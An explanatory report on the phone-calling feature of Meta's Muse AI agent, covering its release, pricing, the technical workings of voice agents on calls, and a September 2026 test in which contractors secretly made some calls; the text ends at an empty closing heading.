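# Phone calls by Meta's Muse assistant for paid subscribers

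## What can Muse's calling feature do, and who can use it?

Muse, Meta's personal AI assistant, can phone businesses for paying subscribers in the United States. A subscriber gives Muse a task that requires a call, and Muse places the call and does the talking. Meta opened the feature to all paying US subscribers on 12 November 2026, and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, announced the change on X.

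Muse can make routine phone calls for users. Bell (2026), in *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*, lists appointments, reservations and waiting on hold. Keverenge (2026), in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, says Muse can call businesses such as restaurants, insurers and cable companies, for reasons that include customer service questions. Qureshi (2026), in *Meta’s Muse AI Can Now Make Phone Calls for You*, says Muse can wait on hold until a human representative picks up. Neither Keverenge nor Qureshi mentions a way for the user to join a call that Muse has started.

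### What Muse is

Muse is an AI agent, software that takes actions for its user as well as answering questions. If a user asks how to cancel a gym membership, an ordinary chatbot will explain the steps, while an agent will try to cancel it. An agent uses a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to interpret and write language. The model works out what to do next, and the software around it carries out the action, such as sending an email or opening a web page. Muse runs on Muse Spark, a family of Meta models that *Introducing Muse*, Meta's launch statement of September, describes as the company's most capable to date.

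Giving Muse a task takes no special skill. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* compares the interface to a text thread, and users can write to Muse in its own app, on the web or in WhatsApp. For example, a user might name a restaurant and ask for a table for four on Friday at seven, or at eight if seven is unavailable. Muse then works on a separate virtual computer in Meta's cloud, so it can continue after the user closes the app. It contacts the user when something changes or when it needs approval for a step, such as sending an email or making a purchase, according to Meta's launch statement. The statement does not mention phone calls, which came two months later.

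Muse also remembers what users tell it. In one of Meta's examples, Muse recalls the dietary restrictions of a user's friends before sending dinner invitations. In principle, it could also use this memory when calling to book a table, since a restaurant may well ask about allergies.

Before November, Muse could already deal with businesses in several ways, including by email. According to the technology site tbreak, Muse can also connect directly to a user's apps, such as a calendar or a shopping service. If a service has no public interface for other programs, Muse can open its website in a browser and log in with details the user supplies. These methods don't help much with a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone, which is one of the uses Qureshi gives for the calls.

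Some businesses have a website but do not want agents using it. Axios reports that Resy, a restaurant booking service, has made clear that it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Calling the restaurant directly avoids Resy. Calls also help with tasks that Meta advertised from the start, such as lowering a bill or negotiating for the user. Getting a better price from a cable company, for example, often takes a phone call, so an agent that could not make calls could do only part of the job.

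### Who can call, and whom

To use the calling feature, a person must be in the United States and pay for one of two subscription plans. Muse's minimum age is 18, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy*. Canadians cannot use the calling feature because, according to Qureshi, it depends on US phone networks and US business databases.

Muse calls only US businesses, for example to ask a pharmacy about its opening hours. Meta has announced no plan to let it call a user's friends or relatives, although Keverenge notes that one rival assistant already calls private individuals who have agreed to it. If Qureshi is right about the business databases, Muse presumably checks a number against some listing before it dials. That would identify a restaurant or an insurer as a business, but it is less clear whether it would identify a plumber who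 works from a personal mobile phone. Small traders like that are the kind of business people still have to call.

Muse can also make calls without Meta's built-in feature, through a company called Bland that sells automated phone calls. Bland publishes instructions for connecting its service to Muse. Once the user gives Muse credentials for Bland's system, Muse can place calls and send texts through it and read the results. Bland's plan for personal agents includes a US phone number and costs $9.99 for the first month and $19.99 a month after that, or $150 a year. With the built-in feature, users don't have to set up a second account, and those who already pay for Muse avoid a second bill.

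### From test to general release

Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, in the United States only. According to *Meta Muse AI代理開放美國付費訂戶 提供語音代撥電話功能* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report that draws on the website Crypto Briefing, Meta first tested phone calls internally, then began a limited public test in mid-September. People helped with some of the calls in the early tests, but Meta stopped this after objections about privacy. The general release followed on 12 November, about eight weeks after the public test began.

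The calling feature, released on 12 November, is easy to confuse with Muse Voice, which Meta gave all its US users on 5 November. Muse Voice lets users talk to Muse aloud or hold a video call with an animated character that represents it. The calling feature lets Muse talk by phone with someone at a business, and only this feature requires a subscription.

Muse found a large audience in the weeks between its launch and the general release of calls, though the figures measure different things:

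- 何 reports more than 2.5 million downloads within a few weeks of the launch.
- By 1 October the app had passed 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*, reported.
- Internal Meta data in The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* put the number of people who gave Muse at least one instruction a week at over 3 million, and the number who used it in any way at over 4 million.
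- The research firm Sensor Tower estimated 10.2 million US downloads within 40 days of launch, a figure that appears in EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026).
- Meta told investors on 21 October that Muse had passed 10 million users, according to PostToday's *Meta ปลื้มยอดใช้งาน Muse ทะลุ 10 ล้าน นิยมใช้ช่วยในการช้อปปิ้ง* (2026), a report from Thailand.

Meta's figure of 10 million is so close to Sensor Tower's count of downloads that it probably includes everyone who had ever tried Muse. Many of them will have stopped using it, since Sensor Tower estimated that about 30% of new US users were still using the app a week after installing it. Advertising brought in some of the people who tried it, and by the same firm's estimate, Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's own advertising spending in the first part of October, up from 23% in September. The weekly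 figures therefore seem a better guide to how many people rely on Muse, although they date from its first weeks and the number may well have grown since.

Only paying subscribers can use the calling feature, and none of these figures is broken down by subscription. Wang told Axios at the launch that the free version should be enough for the vast majority of users. If he was right, only a small share of the 10 million can ask Muse to phone a business.

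### What the plans cost

Meta meters Muse usage in tokens, small units of text or other data that average about three-quarters of a word in English. An agent uses far more tokens than its user sees, because the model rereads web pages and earlier messages as it works. Qureshi gives the prices and weekly allowances of the two paid plans, Power and Maximum. Gizmodo's *Meta’s Muse Let Me Waste a Mind-Boggling Amount of Free Compute* gives the free allowance, citing a post by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

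| Plan | Price per month | Tokens per week | Price per million tokens | Calls to businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 100 million | $0 | No |
| Power | $20 | 500 million | about 0.92 cents | Yes |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion | about 0.77 cents | Yes |

The price per million tokens assumes that a subscriber uses the whole allowance every week, with 52 weeks spread over 12 months. Maximum costs five times as much as Power and gives six times as many tokens, so each token is about a sixth cheaper. This fairly modest discount matters only to people who would run out of tokens on Power. Neither Keverenge nor Qureshi mentions any calling benefit in Maximum that Power lacks, so someone who mainly wants the calls would pay $20 a month for Power.

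Neither writer says how much of the allowance a call uses, or mentions a charge per minute or a cap on the number of calls. The rate matters most for time on hold, which can easily reach 40 minutes and would be annoying to use tokens on.

Most subscribers probably need not worry about calls using up their token allowance. Someone on the Power plan would have to use nearly 50,000 tokens a minute, day and night, to exhaust 500 million in a week. People speak at about 150 words a minute, or about 200 tokens of text. A call will use a good deal more than that, since the model has to process sound and keep going back over the conversation. But even at a million tokens a minute, which would be extraordinary, an hour-long call would use 60 million tokens, or 12% of the week's allowance. Calls alone should not use up a Power plan unless Meta counts them at a special rate, which remains possible.

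### Why calls cost money when so much of Muse is free

Charging for calls fits awkwardly with what Meta's leaders said about the business in September. *Muse's mission* (Reece, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg as saying at Connect, the company's annual conference, that Muse would be free for a huge number of tokens and that Meta expected to profit over time from a small fee on transactions. Wang said subscriptions help cover the cost of computing for "real power users". On both accounts, subscribers pay to use Muse more, but a free user cannot ask Muse to call the dentist even if she has used none of her 100 million tokens.

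Computing costs may be part of the reason. 何 reports that a single Nvidia GB200 chip can run 12 live Muse sessions at once, so a long conversation uses a noticeable share of a very expensive chip. But Muse Voice, which Meta gave to all its US users a week earlier, also involves live speech. If the cost of live speech were the whole explanation, Meta would probably charge for both.

Calls to businesses also carry a cost that chats inside the app don't, because they go over the ordinary telephone network. Bland's price, a rough guide to what the market charges for this kind of service, is almost exactly the price of the Power plan. Meta said in October that more than a quarter of users had used Muse for shopping, with an average order of $200, PostToday reports. Meta could take a small transaction fee from a purchase like that, but not from forty minutes on hold with an insurer or from most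 restaurant bookings. A subscription may be the easiest way to charge for work that doesn't end in a sale.

Meta may also have wanted to discourage abuse, since a free service that calls strangers would attract pranksters. A paywall would help with this, but Meta would not learn much more from it about who its users are, since even free users have to register a payment card, according to tbreak. 何 takes the simplest view, that Meta wanted to link a specific feature directly to revenue. This may well be right, and it is compatible with all the other reasons.

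Muse can also send email, which Meta's launch statement presents as one of the basic tasks of a product it calls free for most of what people need. Meta has since let users give Muse its own email address. Engadget's *How to set up a dedicated email address for your Muse* (2026), a guide published on 30 November, covers this feature. It is unclear whether free accounts get such an address. Much like a phone line, the address lets Muse deal with a business without going through the user's personal account. But an email costs almost nothing to send, and nobody at the business has to stop work to answer it immediately.

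## How does an AI agent carry out a phone call?

An AI agent has to gather the details, dial, work out who or what has answered, hold a conversation and report back. In the earlier example, a Muse subscriber wants a table for four on Friday at seven, or at eight if seven is full, at a restaurant that takes bookings only by phone. *Muse тепер може здійснювати дзвінки до компаній США* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the release, reports that Alexandr Wang suggested using the feature to call such restaurants. Meta has described the inputs and results of a call but very little of how the agent conducts it, so most of the account below comes from research on comparable systems.

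### What Meta has confirmed

*Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a post in which Meta told its employees that Muse calls the business, handles the conversation, completes the request, and returns a transcript and a summary. Ravid Shwartz Ziv, an AI researcher at Meta, gave a more detailed account on X in September. He wrote that Muse had called customer service for him, found its way through the phone menu, waited on hold, spoken with a representative and resolved the problem.

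Contractors were making some of Muse's calls at the time, so his post doesn't prove that software did all of this. But Bell listed waiting on hold as one of the uses at the November release, by which time Meta had reportedly stopped using contractors.

| Step | What Meta or its staff have said about Muse | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the details | Muse remembers details and uses them later | Which questions it asks before a call |
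| Finding the number | Nothing specific | The whole step |
| Dialling | Muse calls US businesses | Which telephone provider connects the call |
| Phone menu and hold | One employee's account covers both | How Muse recognises a menu, or a person |
| Conversation | Muse handles it and completes the request | Which speech design it uses, and how fast it replies |
| Asking the user for approval | Muse asks before purchases and other sensitive actions | Whether it can ask during a call |
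| Report | Muse returns a transcript and a summary | How it produces the transcript |

### From the request to the first ring

The restaurant will want a name and a phone number, and it may ask whether anyone needs a high chair. An agent should get these answers before it calls, because the user may not be available during the call. It also needs limits on what it may accept. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta et al., 2026) describes an agent that negotiates freight rates with trucking companies, starting each negotiation with a target price and a maximum price. For the restaurant booking, the target is seven o'clock and the latest acceptable time is eight.

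Muse can open web pages, so it could take the number from the restaurant's website or from one of the business databases that Qureshi mentions. It then needs a telephone provider, a company that connects software to the ordinary phone network. Neither Meta's launch statement nor Keverenge names the provider Muse uses for its built-in calls.

When Muse calls through Bland instead, the software that talks to the restaurant is apparently separate from the agent that took the request, so the agent has to give that software everything it might need for the call. Meta may well have split the work in a similar way, though it hasn't said so.

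Bland's plan for personal agents also limits users to one call at a time and 60 minutes per outbound call, including time on hold. A user without that plan calls from a number shared with other Bland customers, so the restaurant may have trouble calling back about the table.

### Who, or what, has answered?

A human caller knows at once whether a person or a machine has picked up. Software has to work it out from the sound and the words. Kumar, Agrawal and Sachdeva (2026), in *FEND*, built a system for this at Observe.AI, a company that runs automated calls. It distinguishes four cases, each of which calls for a different action:

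- If a live person answers, the agent should go ahead with the conversation.
- If voicemail answers, it should leave a message and hang up.
- If an automated system answers for an organisation, with a menu or a queue announcement, it should stay on the line.
- If an AI assistant answers for an individual, it should introduce itself and hold a short exchange.

In a random sample of 1,000 of the company's calls, a live person answered 48.1%, voicemail 44.6% and an AI assistant 6.9%. The other four calls reached a menu or another organisation's recording. Calls to restaurants and insurers would surely reach many more menus.

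Older methods are bad at telling live people from answering machines. Asterisk, a widely used open-source telephone program, classifies whoever answers mainly by the length of the greeting and the silences around it. Kumar and colleagues found that it labelled 65.8% of live people as machines with its default settings, and 29.8% even after careful tuning. The rules are designed for a person who answers with a short "hello" and then waits. A restaurant host who gives the name of the restaurant and asks how to help would probably exceed the limit on greeting length.

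FEND labels each call as answered by a person by default and changes the label only if it finds evidence of a machine. One detector detects the beep that follows a voicemail greeting, and another searches the transcript for stock phrases such as "after the tone". A language model also checks the transcript for signs of voicemail or a menu. On the company's own calls, the system mislabelled 7 of 241 live people, or 2.9%.

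Waiting for more evidence improves accuracy, which rose from 94.3% after 5 seconds to 98.2% after 15 on a public set of recordings. But a host who hears nothing for 15 seconds will hang up, so an agent presumably has to start talking on its best guess and correct itself later. FEND allows this correction because its detectors keep running after one of them has fired.

### Phone menus and hold music

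If an automated menu answers, the agent has to choose an option, often by pressing a key. *INSURE-Dial* (2026) prints the instructions for a working agent that phones insurance companies about patients' benefits. The instructions describe menus as having structured phrases such as "press 1 for", predictable pauses, and requests to enter a number, whereas real people vary in tone and don't follow a fixed structure. Under these instructions, the agent should give a menu short, direct answers. If the menu accepts only key presses, the agent should work out from context which key to press.

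Each key on a phone produces two tones at once, and the machine at the other end identifies the key from the pair. The "1" key, for example, combines tones of 697 and 1,209 hertz. If a phone menu accepts only tones, a synthetic voice saying "one" won't work, so the language model needs a separate command that makes the telephone software send the right pair.

While on hold, an AI agent mainly has to notice when the wait ends. Instrumental music gives a speech recogniser nothing to transcribe, which suggests the call is still on hold. Songs with lyrics are harder, and so are recorded messages thanking the caller for waiting. When Kumar and colleagues widened their menu detector's definition to include queue announcements and recorded business greetings, the share of automated systems it caught rose from 60.7% to 96.4% on the recordings they used for tuning.

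A language model that reads the running transcript can also use the content, since an announcement repeats word for word, while an employee might give her name and ask a question. Timing is another clue, because people pause to think and breathe, and Kumar and colleagues found much shorter gaps between words in synthetic speech. This method needs at least four words, however, and only 62 of the 481 people in their sample opened with that many. If the agent is still unsure, it can say hello and see whether the reply makes sense.

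Mistakes matter more for an agent than for a simpler hold feature. Google has long offered a feature that waits on hold and alerts the user when a representative joins. If it gives a false alarm, the user hears a few seconds of hold music. An agent that fails to notice the representative may lose its place in the queue after waiting 40 minutes.

### Two ways to build a voice

Once the host is on the line, the agent needs to understand speech and produce it. Developers generally use one of two designs.

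A cascade links three programs. A speech recogniser turns the host's words into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. Developers can choose, test and replace each program separately, and check the text of a reply before anyone hears it. But the delays of the three programs add up, and the cascade needs another component to detect when the host has finished speaking. The language model also receives only the words, so it can't detect doubt in the host's voice.

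The alternative is a single speech model that takes in audio and produces audio. Some of these models can listen while they speak. Developers have less control because they can't observe or adjust the stages inside the model.

Popoca Moran and colleagues compared the designs directly. They built two cascades from the same speech recogniser, language model and synthesiser, but used two software frameworks, one in Pipecat and one in LiveKit. The third agent used GPT-Live, a speech model from OpenAI. A program played the trucker using 47 recorded lines, so every agent received the same audio, and measured each delay from the trucker's side of the call.

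| | Pipecat (cascade) | LiveKit (cascade) | GPT-Live (single model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a reply | 2,616 ms | 3,090 ms | 2,445 ms |
| Errors in all words | 6.03% | 4.93% | 1.47% |
| Errors in amounts of money | 13.01% | 12.61% | 2.86% |

The single model was only 171 milliseconds faster than Pipecat, a difference small enough to be chance, but it made far fewer errors with amounts. Accuracy with numbers also matters for a restaurant booking, since the call consists largely of them: the date, the time, the size of the party and a phone number. The comparison is limited because all the recordings came from one Spanish speaker and the cascades used a fairly small language model, gpt-4.1-mini. A cascade with a better recogniser might close much of the gap.

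Telephone sound makes speech recognition harder for both designs. The traditional telephone format, which Popoca Moran and colleagues used in their test, takes 8,000 samples per second and so can't carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above that limit. People on the phone work out what was said from context, or spell out a surname.

Neither Meta's launch statement nor the internal post that Koebler quotes indicates which design Muse uses. Muse Voice shows that Meta can run live spoken conversations at scale, but either design could support such conversations.

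### How long does the host wait?

Suppose the host says that seven is full. The wait before the agent replies has several parts, which *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) sets out as a sum for cascades:

time to first sound = detecting the end of the turn + finishing the transcript + first words from the language model + first sound from the synthesiser + playback

A single speech model has fewer parts. *TurnGuide* (2025) calculates 10 milliseconds to convert the first piece of incoming speech into tokens, 300 for the language model and 380 to turn its output back into sound. This comes to 690 milliseconds, but it is a calculation of processing time and leaves out the journey over a network. The measurements for GPT-Live show how much that journey can add:

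| Part of the wait | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| From the end of the host's sentence until GPT-Live begins to answer | 800 |
| Audio's round trip through OpenAI's service | about 1,367 |
| Everything else | about 278 |
| **Total wait** | **about 2,445** |

The last part is approximate because it is the median total minus the other two. More than half of the wait is transport, which a faster model would not shorten. Using a tool, such as one that checks the user's calendar, could add another 900 to 1,100 milliseconds, based on figures from Popoca Moran and colleagues. The host could then wait about 3.5 seconds.

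The most common gap between turns in human conversation is 0 to 200 milliseconds, according to research on ten languages cited by Popoca Moran and colleagues. People can reply this quickly because they plan their reply while the other person is still talking. The agent takes 2,445 milliseconds, at least twelve times as long.

A real call could be slower or faster than this. The test left out the telephone network, which would add some delay. But it also ran on an ordinary PC over Wi-Fi, and Meta could presumably reduce the delay by running Muse and its speech software in the same data centre. *Souffleur* (2026), a project on voice conversations for people on the move, reports delays of 700 to 1,300 milliseconds with another OpenAI speech model. That is fast enough for a usable conversation, but noticeably slower than a person.

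Developers can make a long wait less awkward by having the agent say something like "one second" while it works. Without a filler, the host may well ask if anyone is there just as the reply begins, so that both talk at once. GPT-Live can keep talking while it waits for a tool.

### Whose turn is it?

Part of the delay is deliberate, to make reasonably sure that the host has finished speaking. The simplest rule is to wait for a set length of silence. In the comparison of freight agents, the speech detector needed 200 milliseconds of silence in Pipecat and 550 in LiveKit, and a second component then checked whether the speaker's turn was over.

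When someone is looking something up, a pause doesn't reliably mean they have finished speaking. A host might say "on Friday we have", check the page for three seconds, and finish with "a quarter past eight". An agent that replies after a short silence will interrupt her, and one that always waits for a long silence will be slow even after a plain "yes". A better method, used by the speech model in *Souffleur*, is to consider what the person has said so far and wait longer if the sentence sounds unfinished. The project's earlier cascade often failed to detect the end of a turn, and in a pilot it ended a third of turns only when a three-second timer ran out.

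People often say "ok" or "uh-huh" while someone else is talking, usually to show that they are listening. With default settings, both cascades stopped speaking at almost every such sound and often treated it as an answer. In 3 of 15 Pipecat calls and 2 of 15 LiveKit calls, an "ok" spoken over the agent led it to record a deal that the trucker had not agreed to. GPT-Live did not do this in any of its 15 calls. These numbers are small, but the same mistake could happen in a call to a restaurant. If the host said "ok" while the agent was asking for a table at eight, the agent could take that as a confirmation and hang up without a booking.

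### What if the answer is unexpected?

The user has already approved eight o'clock, so the agent can accept it if seven is full. But the host might offer half past eight or seats at the bar, or ask for a deposit of $25 a head. The agent then has to decide within a few seconds whether its instructions cover the offer.

Some calls avoid this problem. *Meta Muse is People* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a Reuters report that says Muse can be used to check whether a shop has an item in stock and to get price quotes from contractors. In these calls, the agent only collects information, and the user can decide later. By contrast, a booking or a change to an insurance policy commits the user to something.

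Developers can keep an agent within its limits by putting those limits in ordinary code. In the freight agent, a separate function checks each price before the agent may say it. Only this function contains the maximum price, and it returns just "accepted" or "rejected". The language model therefore can't reveal the maximum to a persistent trucker, and it can't agree to a higher price by mistake as long as it uses the function. A booking agent could use a similar function to check times and deposits. Like any other tool, each check would add about a second to the reply.

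According to Meta, nothing Muse does reaches the internet without approval from Sentinel, a separate program on the same virtual computer that asks the user for permission when needed. Sentinel could easily approve or block a call before Muse places it. It is unclear whether Sentinel also checks what Muse says during the call, and checking every sentence would slow the conversation.

Users can set some of Muse's permissions before a call. According to Bland, these can last for a single task or extend to future actions, and users can require approval for calls or for spending. But approving a call doesn't necessarily mean approving a payment during it, such as a $100 deposit.

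If the agent needs a decision during the call, it could do one of three things:

- **Ask while the host waits.** Muse could send the user a message and ask the host for a moment. This works only if the user replies almost at once.
- **Hand over the call.** Google's calling feature lets the user follow a live transcript and take over, as Keverenge notes. It is not clear that Muse can do this.
- **Call back.** The agent could ask the host to keep the table for half an hour, end the call, get the user's answer and ring again.

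Calling back seems the most natural choice for Muse, since it already handles other long tasks this way. The risk is that someone else takes the table in the meantime.

Paying a deposit by phone is also difficult, because something has to read the card number aloud. According to Meta, Muse can use stored payment details but can't see them, and it pays online with a single-use card number. Meta's statement doesn't cover payments by phone. The agent would probably do better to ask the restaurant for a payment link, which the user could approve like any other purchase.

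### Confirming the booking and reporting back

Before hanging up, a careful agent repeats the whole booking: four people, Friday, eight o'clock, and the name. The host can then correct a number that the speech recogniser got wrong. Repeating the booking also guards against the stray "ok", as long as the agent asks a direct question and waits for a clear answer.

According to Meta's internal post, the user then gets a transcript and summary. Meta also says Muse shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do, which would presumably include the call. With Bland, a user can ask Muse what the other person said on the last call, and Bland says Muse will check the transcript and an analysis of the call.

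The transcript is better evidence of what was said than the summary, but its reliability depends on the system's design. In a cascade, the transcript is the same text the language model received. If the recogniser turned "fifteen" into "fifty", the transcript will also contain "fifty", and the user will have no reason to doubt it. With GPT-Live, the transcript arrives separately from the model's processing of the sound, so it can differ from what the model acted on. The user would need a recording to check what the host actually said, and the internal post doesn't mention one.

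## Why did people make some of Muse's calls?

In September 2026, contractors made some of the phone calls that Meta's employees had asked Muse to make. Meta used contractors because some businesses hung up on the AI, and because people completed more calls than the AI did in some of Meta's tests. Meta ended the arrangement within about a week, after employees objected.

Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* for Reuters, and Koebler, for the technology site 404 Media, revealed the test on 22 September. Both had seen Meta's internal posts. Their accounts agree on the main events but quote different employees.

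### A test on Meta's own staff

Meta's employees began testing Muse's phone calls in August, according to Paul. After the launch, Meta gradually gave the feature to some members of the public. On 16 September Ryan Fox, the principal engineer on Muse, announced on X that Meta had expanded this public test, and Alexandr Wang repeated the news. Neither mentioned human callers in the posts that Koebler quotes.

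Meta announced internally that it had added "a human agent layer" to get calls completed. Muse could now pass a request to a trained person, who would place the call and deal with the business. Meta called the product confidential and told employees not to share it with outsiders.

Meta switched on the "human concierge", which it also called "human agent calls", for half of its employees. Employees could join a group to opt out, but someone who missed the announcement could easily have asked Muse to make a call without realising that a stranger might make it.

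Koebler quotes an employee who wrote that a tester learned only afterwards that a person had made the call. The tester had shared information assuming that only the AI would use it, and was worried about what the caller had seen.

It is unclear how often Muse passed calls to people, or how it chose which ones. From Meta's description, the contractor seems to have placed the call, so the business would have heard a human voice from the start. Neither reporter found that the arrangement had reached users outside Meta, and Siegler notes that it was still being tested and was not live for all users.

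### Why Meta wanted human callers

Some businesses refused to talk to Muse. One employee asked it to call his insurance company and reported that the company kept hanging up when it heard that the caller was an AI. Meta added human callers to overcome problems like this, according to the internal posts that Paul saw.

A vice president in Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, wrote that some tests indicated human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. The AI's rate was lower, but Paul doesn't report a number for it. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) describes the AI's rate as "much lower", a stronger claim than the one in the Reuters report it relies on.

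The size of the gap between human and AI success rates matters a good deal. The table shows how many more of every 100 calls would succeed with human callers, for three made-up AI success rates.

| If the AI completes | Extra calls completed by people, per 100 |
|---|---|
| 90 calls in 100 | 5 to 8 |
| 75 calls in 100 | 20 to 23 |
| 60 calls in 100 | 35 to 38 |

Meta would have had a strong reason to add human callers if the AI completed only 60% of calls. If the AI already completed 90%, human callers would have been a modest improvement, and Meta might reasonably have decided that they weren't worth the privacy risk.

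Even the human figure is hard to interpret. Paul doesn't report how many calls Meta tested or what they were for, and people would surely succeed more often at booking haircuts than at negotiating cable bills. The figure also reflects two separate advantages of human callers, who give businesses that reject AI calls no reason to hang up and are less likely to reply late or mistake a stray "ok" for agreement. If hang-ups explain most of the gap, making the AI better at conversation would not close it.

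The vice president wrote that Meta was still "hillclimbing" AI calling, an engineering term for making many small changes to a system and keeping those that raise a measured score. The remark suggests that Meta used human callers to offer a reliable service while the software improved. Their calls could also have given Meta examples of how to handle difficult conversations, although neither reporter says Meta used the calls for training.

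Competition may have added to the hurry. Siegler thinks Meta was rushing to match products such as Instinct, a startup's agent that can also make calls.

### What employees objected to

Many of the objections concerned privacy. A contractor needs little more than a name and a time to book a haircut, but Muse may have far more information about its user from email, a calendar and earlier conversations. One employee wrote that Meta was "one bug away" from giving human callers information they did not need, and was baffled that anyone thought the feature was worth the risk.

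Some calls would expose private details even if the software worked perfectly. An insurer often asks for a policy number and date of birth before it discusses a claim, so the caller needs them. Koebler gives the example of a sensitive doctor's appointment, which a user might happily leave to software but not to a stranger in a call centre.

Meta told employees that their data was safe because the contractors had received a lot of training. An employee replied that training is not a security mechanism. This seems right, because training can make a contractor less likely to misuse a home address but doesn't stop the contractor from seeing it. Meta could also have limited what appeared on the contractor's screen, for example to the name and time for a haircut, but neither reporter says whether it did.

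Employees also thought that human callers would undercut one of Muse's main selling points. At the launch, Meta had stressed that each user's virtual computer was isolated and that passwords were stored separately and securely. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that these assurances concern where the software runs and don't cover human callers. Meta may therefore have kept its promises as worded, but few users who read them would have expected call-centre staff to make some of the calls.

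Many people were also reluctant to trust Meta. Siegler, who admires Muse, writes that many of his readers have trouble imagining using such a product because it comes from Meta. A year earlier, Fortune (2025) covered a report on contractors who said they could see personal information in people's chats with Meta's AI. Meta replied that it had strict policies on who could see personal data. Human review of this sort is common in the industry. But those contractors were reading chats to improve a model, while a contractor who phones a user's doctor has to use the information and repeat some of it to someone else.

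Other employees worried about publicity. One asked why human callers counted as a feature, since the press could conclude that Meta's AI was not good enough to work without people. Another predicted headlines about Meta using humans behind the scenes and begged the company to at least let users choose. Koebler's headline, about AI agent calls "actually made by humans in a call center", closely matched this prediction.

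The lasting damage is harder to see. Meta's shares slipped 0.6% on the day of the reports, after rising more than 20% since Muse's launch. The story may have put some people off, but downloads still roughly doubled by 1 October.

### The racist reference

One employee asked Muse to call his internet and cable provider and negotiate his bill. When he read the transcript, he found that the contractor had made a racist reference during the call, Paul reports. She doesn't quote the reference or say who it was about.

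The vice president apologised to the employee and promised that the contractor would not work on any Meta project again. AI callers can say offensive things too, but the case shows a particular problem with hidden human callers. The contractor spoke for a customer who had not chosen him or her, and the provider could have blamed the customer for the remark. The employee found out only because he read the transcript, and a user who read only a summary might never have known.

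### How Meta responded

The vice president conceded that "it was a miss" to start testing calls by contractors without proper disclosures, but she did not say that using people was wrong in itself. She said the company had "rolled back this feature" for now, which left Meta free to bring human callers back.

Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that the response from employees was "overwhelmingly positive" and that the test was meant to gather feedback so that Meta could add privacy and safety protections before a public release. He also said that Meta was working with merchants to improve the feature and would release it only when it was ready and had the proper disclosures.

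Roberts's description of the feedback is hard to reconcile with the posts the reporters saw. It could still be accurate, because people with complaints are more likely to write long posts than people who were satisfied. Some employees may also have liked the results but disliked the method. But he gave no numbers, and Meta would have had little reason to withdraw the feature so quickly if the feedback had been almost all praise.

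Stanciuc notes that Roberts did not say what the disclosures would be or who would receive them. Meta could tell the user before the call that a contractor will see the request. It could also tell the business that the caller works for Meta's contractor and is not the customer's own assistant. Telling only the user would address most of the employees' complaints, but the business would still not know who was calling.

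### Facebook's earlier assistant, M

Meta had tried something similar a decade earlier, when it was called Facebook. In August 2015 it announced M, an assistant inside its Messenger app. M could book appointments, order flowers and deal with customer service, according to CNNMoney's *Facebook to shut down M, its personal assistant* (2018). Meta now offers to do much the same chores with Muse.

BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge* explains that M's software drafted a reply to each message and a contractor checked it. The contractor sent the draft if it made sense and wrote a new one if it didn't. Each reply gave the software an example to learn from, and Facebook hoped the software would eventually need much less help.

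People also made phone calls for Facebook's assistant M. In 2015 a BuzzFeed News reporter used M to order a visit from parrots, and a woman phoned Happy Birds, the business that owned them. Julie Cardoza of Happy Birds said the woman seemed to be the customer's personal assistant but could not answer her questions. The order took four or five calls. Cardoza did not know she was dealing with Facebook until a reporter told her, according to BuzzFeed News' *Using Parrots To Pull The Curtain Back On Facebook's M*.

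Paul cites later media estimates that people carried out about 70% of M's tasks. This number is probably rough, since it may have come from a figure for Messenger's bots as a whole. MediaPost's *Facebook Chatbots Hit 70% Failure Rate* reports that those bots met 30% of requests without a person. Weinberg's *Behind Facebook’s Messenger Missteps* also reports that people did most of M's work.

| | Facebook M | Muse's human concierge |
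|---|---|---|
| When | August 2015 to January 2018 | About a week in September 2026 |
| Who could use it | About 2,000 people in California | Half of Meta's employees |
| What people did | Checked and wrote replies, phoned businesses | Phoned businesses |
| Share of the work done by people | About 70%, a rough estimate | Not disclosed |
| What users knew | Facebook announced that people supervised M | At least one tester learned only after the call |

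The user numbers for M come from Quartz, which also reports that Facebook disclosed that people supervised M when it announced the service. Users still could not tell which replies came from a person. *MIT Technology Review*, in a passage quoted by Big Medium, wrote that a human "invisibly" took over whenever the software failed to understand a request.

M never became cheap enough to offer widely. Weinberg reports that Facebook's researchers first estimated that the software would need tens of thousands of requests before it could book a restaurant without human help, and later raised the estimate to many millions. Facebook closed M on 19 January 2018, saying that it had learned a lot. According to The Register's *Facebook gives its 007s license to kill M* (2018), a service so dependent on people obviously could not have grown beyond a small test.

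Muse could already make calls without contractors, because today's language models can hold a conversation that M's software could not. Meta needed contractors for M to work at all.

Other companies have also used people to do work that customers thought was automated, or to back it up. TechSpot lists several:

- **Nate**, a shopping app, advertised automatic purchases, but workers in the Philippines and Romania completed many of them by hand.
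- **Amazon** reportedly had people review about 700 of every 1,000 purchases at its "Just Walk Out" shops in 2022, though Amazon disputed the figures.
- **Presto Automation** revealed in 2023 that staff elsewhere had to step in on around 70% of the orders its drive-through system took.

Google, too, used human callers for some bookings made through Duplex, its earlier calling system.

### Do people make any of the calls now?

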